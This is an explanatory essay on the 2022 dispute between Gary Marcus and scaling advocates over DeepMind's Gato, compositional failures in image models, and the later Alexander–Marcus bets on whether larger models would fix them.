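# Gary Marcus's "The New Science of Alt Intelligence" and the dispute over scaling

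## What was Gato, and why did a DeepMind researcher say "The Game is Over"?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* in May 2022 as the first issue of his Substack newsletter. He was answering Nando de Freitas, a research director at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who had just declared on Twitter that "The Game is Over" and that human-level AI was now a matter of scale. Marcus thought that making the neural networks of the day larger would not fix their characteristic mistakes, and that AI needed ideas from the study of human thought.

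### Neural networks, scaling and symbols

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The parameters start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network also gives good answers on examples that were not in its training data.

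Scaling means giving such a network more parameters, more training data and more computation. Confidence in scaling came from experience with transformers, the network design behind large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. As The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* explained during the dispute, transformers since OpenAI's GPT-1 had improved, sometimes in leaps, as their parameters and data grew. GPT-3, the best-known language model in early 2022, had 175 billion parameters.

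The argument is about how to achieve artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Marcus defines AGI as AI at least as good, as resourceful and as wide-ranging as human intelligence. Others use the term more loosely, and some researchers reject it.

In symbolic AI, a programmer writes facts and rules in explicit symbols, and the computer applies the rules step by step. Given the rule "if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z", a program can draw the right conclusion about any three people, including people who appear in no example. But somebody has to write the rules, and hand-written rules work badly for tasks like recognizing a cat in a photograph. A neural network can learn to recognize the cat from examples, but its knowledge is spread over millions of numbers, and nothing guarantees that it will apply a regularity to every case as a rule-based program does.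 Researchers have argued for decades about which approach to build on, and some, including Marcus, want to combine the two.

### How Gato worked

Gato belongs on the neural side. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes it as a single transformer, with one set of parameters, that could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

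To make this possible, the researchers converted every kind of data into tokens, the small units that a language model processes one after another. They split text into word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own number, and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in reading order. Button presses were already whole numbers. A robot's joint readings and forces vary continuously, so the researchers compressed them into a fixed range, sorted them into 1,024 bins, and used the bin number as the token. A recording of somebody playing a game or moving a robot arm then becomes one long sequence that alternates between what the agent observed and what it did.

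From there the training is close to that of a language model. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that really came next. In symbols, it minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $m_l$ is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. The zeros matter. Gato learned what to write and what to do, but its training never required it to predict what the camera or the screen would show next.

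To use Gato, an operator prompted it with a demonstration of the task, followed by the current observation. The network generated an action token by token, the game or robot carried it out, and the new observation was added to the end of the input. The input could hold only 1,024 tokens, too few for a useful demonstration of an unfamiliar task, so the researchers had to train Gato's parameters further to teach it something new.

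Gato was small, with about 1.2 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was nearly 150 times larger. The researchers kept Gato small so that it could control a robot arm in real time.

The training data covered 604 tasks, nearly all of them control tasks such as games and simulated robots. For most of these, the data came from specialist agents that had each learned one or a few tasks by trial and error, and Gato learned to imitate them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched the specialist on far fewer, somewhere under 200 by the paper's chart. Malay Mail (2022) misread the 450 figure, telling readers that Gato beat an expert more than half the time on those tasks, a much stronger result than DeepMind reported.

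Reed and colleagues also trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training data, the larger networks scored clearly higher on average. This result did much to encourage talk of scale. It suggests that larger networks perform better, but it comes from three model sizes across a fifteenfold range, and the scores are for tasks that Gato had trained on.

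Results on new tasks were more mixed. The researchers held four tasks out of the training data, then gave Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each and compared it with a network that started from random parameters. Gato's earlier training helped when the new task resembled old ones, but not on the Atari game Boxing, which looks unlike most of the other data.

### De Freitas's thread

One of the first sceptics was Tristan Greene, an editor at the technology site The Next Web, who published *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022) on May 13. Greene admired the system, but compared it to a games console that stores 600 different games, rather than one game that a person can play in 600 ways. He called Gato "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". He thought neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had solved the first problem on the way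 to AGI, which is building a system that can learn new things without training. He also thought AGI would probably not arrive in our lifetimes.

The comparison to a console is a little unfair, because Gato's tasks share every parameter and a console's games share nothing. But it raises the right issue, which is whether that sharing helps Gato learn a new game. If it does not, Gato differs from a console mostly in how it stores its tasks.

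De Freitas, a co-author of the Gato paper, answered the next day in a thread that Greene reprinted in a second article for The Next Web. The thread opens with "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" and then lists what remained to be done. De Freitas did not explain the items, so the explanations below are interpretations, presented alongside the state of Gato at the time.

| Item in the thread | Probable meaning | Gato in May 2022 |
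|---|---|---|
| "bigger" | More parameters | 1.2 billion, against GPT-3's 175 billion |
| "safer" | Less harmful output and behavior | A research system, not a public product |
| "compute efficient" | The same results from less calculation | Small enough for one robot arm |
| "faster at sampling" | Quicker output | Speed limits on the robot kept the network small |
| "smarter memory" | Use of information from further back | 1,024 tokens |
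| "more modalities" | More kinds of input and output, such as sound | Text, images, button presses, joint readings and movements |
| "INNOVATIVE DATA" | New sources and kinds of training data | Mostly recordings of specialist agents |
| "on/offline" | Learning from live attempts as well as recordings | Recordings only |

Only the first item is about size. Much of the rest reads like a list of Gato's own shortcomings, which de Freitas knew well. He wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" is what will deliver AGI. The one line of research he named as necessary was S4, a network design for handling very long sequences, which might supply the missing memory. He was therefore proposing more than adding parameters to Gato, as Marcus acknowledged.

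De Freitas did rule out a return to symbols. Research on memory was needed, he wrote, but "Philosophy about symbols isn't." He said symbols were tools in the world, and big networks had "no issue creating them and manipulating them". On this view, a network trained on enough text and code will learn to use words, numbers and variables as people do, without an engineer programming that ability in.

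If the better memory, new data and new ways of training on the list all count as scaling, though, almost any improvement to a neural network will seem to confirm that scale was the answer. That makes the thread's claim about scale much harder to test than its claim about symbols.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

De Freitas closed by appealing to authority. He wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was right, adding a cat emoji but no explanation. He said Rich Sutton was right too, but called Sutton's lesson "rather sweet" instead of bitter, and said he had learned it from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton a decade earlier.

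The reference is to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019) that the Gato paper also cites. Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, the price of computation keeps falling, but researchers plan as though the amount available to them were fixed. They therefore try to improve programs by building in human knowledge, which works for a while. When much more computation becomes available, the built-in knowledge gets in the way, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation performs better.

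Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course some 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. The lesson is bitter because researchers find the losing method, building in human knowledge, satisfying.

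Sutton tells researchers to stop building in simple ideas of space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only the general methods by which a system can find such things for itself. That counts against hand-made symbolic machinery, which helps explain why de Freitas liked it, but it is weaker support for Gato than the thread implies. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and Gato did no search. He also wants agents that "can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A network that imitates recordings of other agents doesn't fit that goal well. The essay also argues from the past success of general methods, which gives a reason to bet on them but doesn't show that any particular one, such as the transformer, will lead to AGI.

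### How others received Gato and the thread

Much of the press took de Freitas to mean that AGI had nearly arrived. The headline of Cuthbertson's article in The Independent, *'The Game is Over'* (2022), attributed to DeepMind itself the claim that it was "on verge" of human-level AI, though de Freitas had marked the statement as his own opinion. He was more modest in his replies to other researchers. When Alex Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge must be unable to tell the machine from a person, de Freitas replied "Far still." He also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face". Two of his co-authors, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, declined to make predictions about AGI when a reporter interviewed them for MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022), and Kay compared making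 them to predicting the stock market.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favored neural networks over symbolic AI but disagreed with de Freitas. On May 17 he wrote that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, because some fundamental concepts were still missing. According to The Decoder, he thought machines had to learn, among other things, how the world works by observing it and how to predict the effects of their own actions so that they can plan. Gato's training objective did not include this kind of prediction. In *Scaling False Peaks*, the software writer Kevlin Henney (2022) compared AGI through scale to a false summit, a lower peak that looks like the top from below. He argued that growth in most systems works up to a point and then requires a different way of organizing things, much as a company cannot become Amazon by making its spreadsheets bigger. Henney was arguing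 by analogy and offered no evidence about where that point lies for neural networks.

It was also unclear what the shared network was for, since DeepMind had first needed specialist agents to produce most of the recordings used to train Gato. Anyone who has those agents can run the right one for each task, or train the closest one a little further for a new task. A single network is worth the trouble if practice at one task helps with another, or if the specialists are not available, as when the recordings come from people.

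The evidence on this was thin in 2022. When Reed and colleagues trained a network on Atari alone, it played 44 games at human level or better, against 23 for Gato. They took this as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. That is possible, but the result also means that training on other tasks brought no visible benefit to the games at Gato's size. In *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), specialists in robotics and simulated agents concluded that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", though they expected such unified models to keep advancing. The undisputed gain was that Gato held all its skills at once. MIT Technology Review pointed out that DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero had to forget Go before it could learn chess. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A Generalist Agent New DeepMind Publication* thought this was the real achievement, because anyone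 with hundreds of specialist agents could now merge them into one model.

Later generalist agents did better against specialists, but unlike Gato, they were not trained from scratch. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) presents an agent for robot manipulation, navigation, video games and control of computer interfaces that matched or beat specialist systems on some tests. In a simulated task of finding and picking up objects, it succeeded 83% of the time in new scenes. Its developers started with a language model that could already process images. The agent recovered poorly from its mistakes when trained only by imitation, so they added training by live trial and error, roughly what de Freitas had asked for under "on/offline".

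## What does Marcus's post argue, and how strong are its arguments?

Marcus started writing on the morning he saw de Freitas's thread. He criticizes a whole style of research, with Gato as one example. He calls it Alt Intelligence, a name he credits to the AI entrepreneur Naveen Rao, and defines it as using masses of data as a substitute for human-like intelligence. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of AI, looked to the human mind for ideas, but Marcus thinks many of the field's current leaders don't care about the mind at all.

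Marcus argues that the best systems of 2022 make mistakes that no attentive person would make. He says critics described similar mistakes in 1988, and that these have persisted as training data grew from megabytes to gigabytes and parameters from millions to trillions. Neural networks have solved some problems, but in his view this doesn't show that the same method will solve the others. He concludes that researchers who want AGI should learn from how people reason, understand the physical world and acquire language.

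Marcus concedes more than his tone suggests. He writes that scaling "hasn't worked yet" but that it might, and he sees nothing wrong with pursuing it, since nobody knows how to match human intelligence. He calls de Freitas's view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admits that the name is not entirely fair, because de Freitas knows that size alone won't be enough. He also doesn't want a copy of the human mind, with its poor memory and its biases. He says the Wright brothers didn't mimic birds but learned something from them about controlling flight.

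### A red cube on a blue cube

The post's main example comes from DALL-E 2, the image generator OpenAI presented in April 2022. It could produce a convincing photograph of an astronaut riding a horse, but it had trouble with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

The difficulty is one of compositionality. The meaning of a phrase depends on its parts and on how they fit together, so a system that registers only which words occur will miss some of it. Suppose a program represents each word by a list of numbers, $e(\text{word})$, and represents a caption by adding the lists up:

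$$e(\text{red}) + e(\text{cube}) + e(\text{on}) + e(\text{blue}) + e(\text{cube})$$

Addition ignores order. "A blue cube on a red cube" produces exactly the same total, and nothing in that total indicates which cube is on top. A symbolic description avoids the problem by giving each cube a label:

$$\text{red}(a),\ \text{cube}(a),\ \text{blue}(b),\ \text{cube}(b),\ \text{on}(a,b)$$

Changing the last item to $\text{on}(b,a)$ makes the same symbols describe the opposite scene. A rule such as "if $x$ is on $y$, then $y$ is under $x$" works for both scenes and for any other pair of objects.

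Five objects and five colors, with each color used once, can be paired in $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ ways, and a list of the words is the same for all of them. One remedy is a separate unit for every colored object, such as "red cube" or "blue ball", which takes only 25 units. But there are 625 ways to put one of those 25 kinds of object on another, and even a unit for each would not cover "behind" or "inside".

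DALL-E 2 had other problems of this kind. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tried 14 captions, generating ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. When a caption named two or three objects, the system usually drew them all. It also usually included each requested feature, though not always on the correct object. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that recognizes the words but handles their arrangement poorly. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson chose difficult captions on purpose, and they noted that an illustrator who can pick the best of ten images needs much less from the system than someone relying on it for safety. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, an independent test from August 2022, found the same weakness with very simple relations.

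The failure was real, but it is less clear how far it applies to neural networks in general, because OpenAI's researchers had a specific explanation for it. DALL-E 2 drew from a numerical summary of an image, produced by a network called CLIP that learns to match pictures with captions, rather than directly from the caption. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the source of the cube example, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues suspected that this summary does not tie colors to objects. When they gave the system the summary of a real picture and had it redraw the scene, it often swapped the colors. GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI network that did not use such summaries, did better with the cubes. Marcus mentions this in brackets and calls it interesting, but it deserves more attention, since GLIDE is also a neural network without symbolic machinery and had less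 of the problem.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, traced the weakness to CLIP's training. They showed networks a picture with two captions that differed only in which object had which property. In one pair, the correct caption had a crouched cat and an open door, and the wrong one swapped the two adjectives. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another network, BLIP, scored 88%, but only 56% on relations expressed by verbs, such as which of two things is eating the other. These networks are usually tested on finding the right caption in a large collection, and scrambling the words of the captions barely hurt their performance on that test. CLIP was trained on much the same task, so its training did little to reward learning word order. When the researchers added scrambled captions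 to the training as wrong answers, the results improved significantly.

This is a problem for both sides. It isn't clear that more data of the same kind would have taught CLIP what it was missing, which counts against the view that size alone is enough. But the remedy was to train an ordinary neural network, with no symbols built in, on different examples, and de Freitas had put "INNOVATIVE DATA" on his list.

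### The critics of 1988

Marcus says that the failures of neural networks "have not changed" since 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker each pointed them out in an article written with a co-author. The complaints in the two articles are quite different.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about the human mind. They observed that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because the entries are independent. Speakers never have such gaps, so they must build sentences, and presumably thoughts, out of reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the networks of the day, then known as connectionist models, did not explain systematicity.

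They also anticipated the remedy of adding more units. Suppose one unit stands for "John as the one who acts", another for "Mary as the one acted on", and so on. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, these units don't record whether John loves Mary or Sally. A unit for every complete combination would fix that, but the system would then need about as many units as the language has sentences.

In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince examined one small network, which David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built to learn the past tense of English verbs. They listed eight faults, including that the network could not represent certain words, could learn rules that no human language has, and failed to master the past tense. They blamed many of these faults on its connectionist design.

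So neither article is an early report of DALL-E 2's mistakes. The errors are similar, because swapping the cubes is much like confusing the lover with the loved. But "have not changed" is a claim about a trend, and Marcus does not measure how often networks of different sizes made such errors, so the errors could have become much rarer without disappearing.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that a network could behave systematically, for example by implementing a symbol system as a computer's circuits do. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the challenge was to explain why minds are always systematic, and that systematic behavior alone does not explain this. A system could store four sentences as a list and use all four perfectly, but the list would not explain why every mind with that language has exactly those four.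 They also retested a transformer that other researchers had trained on small artificial languages and offered as an answer to the challenge. It performed poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, so it did not behave systematically in that test.

De Freitas had said that big networks have "no issue" creating symbols and manipulating them. Marcus replied that this ignored both history, since many enthusiasts for neural networks had spent decades arguing against symbols, and the cubes. There is now more direct evidence about what happens inside networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks represent a sentence by pairing each word with its role. The scheme they looked for, which dates from 1990, multiplies the numbers for a word by the numbers for its role and adds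 up the results. In a tiny version, let the rows of a table stand for "cats" and "dogs" and the columns for subject and object. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The tables differ even though the words are the same. Every sentence also uses the same few word and role codes, so the number of units doesn't grow rapidly.

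McCoy and colleagues replaced the internal representations of several networks with ones computed by a formula of this type, and the networks behaved almost as before. When they edited a representation to move "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer. They found such structure in all seven language models they examined, including GPT-2-XL from 2019, so at least one of them already had it when Marcus wrote. These results suggest that symbolic structure matters for language, as Marcus had long maintained, and show that a network can acquire it by training, as de Freitas claimed. They don't show that a network will use that structure reliably in every case.

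### The case for symbols

Marcus says little in the post about what should replace scaling. He points instead to *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book in which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called for a fundamental rethink to build AI that people can trust. He had also made the case for symbols two months before the post, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.

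Marcus explains there that symbols are just codes, like the binary number that stands for the letter A. The important thing is to process them as algebra does. If $x = y + 2$ and $y = 12$, then $x = 14$, and the same step works for any other value of $y$. He wants hybrids of symbols and neural networks, and he gives four reasons. First, much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form. Second, deep learning struggled even with arithmetic. Third, symbols were better suited to complex reasoning, to relations between parts and wholes, and to formal proofs that a system works. Fourth, neural networks are black boxes, so engineers can't easily find out why one went wrong.

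Marcus's complaint about arithmetic depends on how good networks were in 2022, but his complaint about black boxes applies even to more accurate networks, because a network can give the right answer and still be impossible to check. His best evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, an old computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorize the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

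He also praises AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. In the post, however, he describes AlphaGo as a success of Alt Intelligence that owed little to human intelligence. Both descriptions can be true, but only if using symbols and learning from how people think are separate pieces of advice. Marcus tends to offer them together, though an engineer could use symbols without studying psychology.

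His example of a useful symbolic program is Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature by the computer scientist Sumit Gulwani. If a column contains "Grace Hopper", "Alan Turing" and a thousand other names, and the user types "G. Hopper" beside the first, Flash Fill searches for a small program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G. Hopper". The program is made of steps such as copying part of a cell or inserting fixed text. Many programs would work for the first name. One always prints "G. Hopper". Another prints "G." and the last word of the cell, which gives the wrong initial for Turing. A third copies the first letter, adds a full stop and a space, and copies the last word. Flash Fill ranks the candidates by built-in preferences, picks the third and runs it on the whole column. It can work from a single example because its designers supplied most of the necessary knowledge when they chose the steps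 and the ranking preferences.

Marcus offered Flash Fill as an answer to Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", and he doubted that "any pure deep learning/big data system" could match it. As a claim about ability, this no longer holds up well. Language models now write far longer programs than the ones Flash Fill finds, and they can easily shorten a list of names after one example. The doubt holds up better as a claim about reliability. Flash Fill applies the same program to every row, so a user who checks a few rows learns something about the rest. A network that produces each cell separately could still get a later row wrong. It could avoid that risk by writing a formula for the spreadsheet to run, but then a symbolic program would be doing part of the work and the system would no longer be "pure" in Marcus's sense. Flash Fill is also a narrow tool, so its success shows that hand-built knowledge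 can be very useful, but not that AGI requires it.

Marcus has not claimed that a hybrid of language models and classical AI would be enough by itself. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared language models to fast, reflexive thought and classical AI to slow deliberation, and said that combining them "might get us part of the way there".

### From past failure to future failure

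Marcus is right that success on some problems doesn't guarantee success on all of them, and he calls it "sheer inductive folly" to assume it does. But he also extrapolates from the past when he argues that larger networks will probably keep making these mistakes because networks have made them since 1988. The mistakes have persisted even as networks grew much larger, which is some evidence for his prediction. De Freitas had the same kind of evidence for his optimism, since he too was guessing that a trend would continue.

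Marcus's evidence is good enough to answer De Freitas's bold claim, since he only had to show that the game was not over. But he ends with a stronger claim, that AGI will require learning from humans and that it is "sheer hubris to believe otherwise", and drops his earlier "might". Nothing in the post rules out a network that overcomes its mistakes in some way that people never use.

Another difficulty is that a system may work well even if it doesn't think like a person. Marcus writes that if either of his children routinely made errors like these, he would take them to a neurologist at once. Such errors would be alarming in a child because we know how children normally develop, but in a machine built on other principles they may mean only that its weak points are different from a person's.

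In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange published on Aaronson's blog that June, Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether enlarging such networks is the way to better AI. His evidence that people work differently would stand even if the output improved. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. He also doubted that larger models would avoid the same blunders, because he thought they lacked a model of the world. But he allowed that they might, and compared AI to airplanes, which outdo birds in some ways while working differently.

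Although Pinker mostly sided with Marcus, part of his essay undercuts the post. He thought the idea of "general intelligence" was meaningless and asked why anyone would want to emulate human intelligence in a machine when they could build the best possible translator or driver. Aaronson answered that an AI able to say whatever Einstein would say, a thousand times faster, would clearly be superintelligent, even if the word is hard to define. Pinker replied that scientific discovery depends on searching in the right places and on experiments, which take time. They did not settle the engineering question, but Aaronson expected it to become much clearer over the rest of the decade, as researchers enlarged the models and found out whether the larger models could, for instance, produce original mathematical proofs.

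### Who replied

The post had support from Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind. He had published some of the mistakes Marcus cites, which were made by Flamingo, a DeepMind system that answers questions about pictures. Marcus also quotes him as seeing "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalization. Shanahan's claim is narrower than Marcus's position, since it concerns the evidence from one system and recommends no alternative.

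Greene quoted the post at length in May, in a second Next Web article on Gato. Greene called it a "fiery (yet respectful)" rebuttal and agreed with it, adding that AGI might be decades or even centuries away. An essay in Noema discussed Marcus's views on symbols but not this post. It reported that many deep-learning researchers believed their networks were already reasoning with symbols, and it described Marcus as believing that deep learning could make no further progress. That overstates his position in the Nautilus essay, where he wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and wanted to keep deep learning as one part of a hybrid.

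Marcus wrote in October 2022 that De Freitas "never replied". By then Marcus was calling the view scaling maximalism and predicting outright that scaling would not lead to AGI. Of his critics, the blogger Scott Alexander pressed him hardest that summer. Alexander expected larger models to stop making the mistakes Marcus had pointed out.

The dispute was about what AI could do and whether people could rely on it. Marcus wrote that Gato "doesn't align with human values" and that nobody should trust it with critical tasks, but he did not argue in the post that AI might cause human extinction.

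## Were critics right that larger models would stop making these mistakes?

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tested his confidence in larger models against Marcus's own examples. He was responding to a series of articles Marcus had written about AI failures since 2020. Alexander did not name "The New Science of Alt Intelligence", published a few weeks earlier, but its argument is much like theirs, so his results are relevant to it too.

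### Old prompts, newer model

Alexander's *My Bet* describes a cycle. A company releases an impressive AI, and a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. Within a year or two a bigger model does the tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

In a January 2020 essay, Marcus listed prompts that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, completed badly. For example, it wrote that two trophies plus another made five, and that somebody who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Alexander gave nine of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one grades. He also tried a similar example for each, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's sentences to the training data by hand.

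One of the apparent mistakes was debatable. GPT-3 completed a prompt about a speaker who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, by saying the speaker was fluent in Spanish, where Marcus expected English. Alexander defended this answer because Americans don't normally tell one another that they speak English, and GPT-3 was meant to continue a text plausibly. When he reworded the sentence to be about the speaker's first language, GPT-3 answered English. Some of the apparent mistakes therefore came from unclear prompts.

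Alexander next tested a newer version of GPT-3 on six prompts that the original had failed in Marcus and Ernest Davis's August 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. In one, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and the original GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and in the original's continuation the door is cut in half. In the newer version's continuations, the drinker takes a sip and the table's legs are removed. Alexander scored the newer version 4.5 out of six, giving half a point for a continuation in which a lawyer still wore a bathing suit to court but was ready to apologize for it.

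He concluded that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two". His own scores don't fully support this, since the newer GPT-3 still got several wrong. But he also wrote that none of this proved Marcus wrong about human-like intelligence.

### What a corrected answer shows

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer had gone up, which he attributed mainly to more data about how people use words. He thought the models still lacked a world model, an internal representation of things and their causes that a system can reason with, so anyone who tried could still make them fail with new examples. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same result.

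Marcus added a more technical objection from Davis in a postscript. Alexander "only tested examples that the old version got wrong", so he could not have noticed any question on which the newer version did worse.

The problem is easy to see with a model that never changes. Suppose it gets every question right half the time, at random, and somebody asks it 100 questions. It will fail about 50. Asked those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, and will seem to have fixed half its failures. Among the 50 it got right the first time, about 25 answers would now be wrong, but nobody repeats those questions. With nine failed prompts, such a model has an even chance of getting five or more right on the second attempt. It will get seven or more right about 9% of the time:

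$$\frac{\binom{9}{7}+\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = \frac{46}{512} \approx 0.09$$

The low end of Alexander's first result could be luck if GPT-2 was right half the time on questions like these, but that rate seems high. If it was right one time in ten, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting five of nine right on a second attempt. Nobody had measured the rate, and settling the matter would require giving both models the whole list several times. Davis did part of this by putting the full set of questions from the Technology Review article to the newer GPT-3. He found fewer bizarre answers and some corrections, but some answers had become worse, and the overall improvement was much smaller than Alexander's six prompts suggested.

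It is also unclear whether Alexander was testing the effect of size. He called the newer GPT-3 "bigger", but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of these models. The reruns are decent evidence that newer models made fewer of the old mistakes, but they do little to show that size was the reason.

### GPT-3, a brain and a five-year-old

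In a second post that week, Alexander argued from size. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion. He said nobody can calculate how many the human brain has, but offered 100 trillion as an "irresponsible answer". On that figure, a network 100,000 times smaller than a brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason noticeably better. He could not see why Marcus concluded from this that such networks would stop short of human ability. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, some later GPT might solve them all.

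The percentages are invented, and two points on a curve aren't enough to show where it levels off. But Alexander only needed to show that the question was open, and he put his confidence in his theory at close to 50-50.

Alexander also doubted that a world model is something a mind simply has or lacks. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He argued that a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so her wrong answers don't prove that she has no world model, and GPT-3's don't prove that it has none either. Adults make such mistakes too when they are dreaming or not concentrating. He thought that the brain starts with simple pattern-matching and builds up to logic in layers, and that a large enough network might do the same.

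One child is a very small sample, and similar scores can come from quite different processes. Still, the comparison weakens an inference Marcus relies on a good deal, that silly mistakes indicate a missing faculty.

Alexander complained that Marcus could not name any kind of problem that larger GPTs would never solve. Marcus named one in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole movies, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh. It is hard to check whether a bigger GPT-3 could do this, because later models differ from GPT-3 in much more than size.

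### The bet on pictures

The exchange had started after Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, which kept attaching features to the wrong objects, as it had with the red and blue cubes. He expected the problem to go away with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought solving it would take something close to full human intelligence, and the two bet $100 on the outcome.

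They agreed on five prompts, which involved an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, a raven with a key in its mouth, a cat in a top hat, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. The best image model available on June 1, 2025, would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

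| Date | Model | Prompts drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Raters at Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won the bet because Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. The data-labeling company Surge AI had ten people check the pictures, and only the cat clearly passed. They split evenly over whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. Imagen did not draw people, so robots stood in for them, and nobody thought that the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

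Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o drew all five scenes on the first try, and that Gwern agreed Alexander had clearly won. Alexander was right that the models would improve but much too optimistic about how quickly. In 2022 he had predicted that a bigger DALL-E 3 would solve all of these problems within a year or two. DALL-E 3 arrived roughly on schedule but managed only two of the five scenes.

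In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but objected to the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality in images. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have been in the training data, and a company could have produced extra examples to cover them. He then asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor with a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row, giving the bear two heads and the bicycle a wheel. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour and predicted that people would still find them easily at the end of 2027, because he thought the limits were built into large language models.

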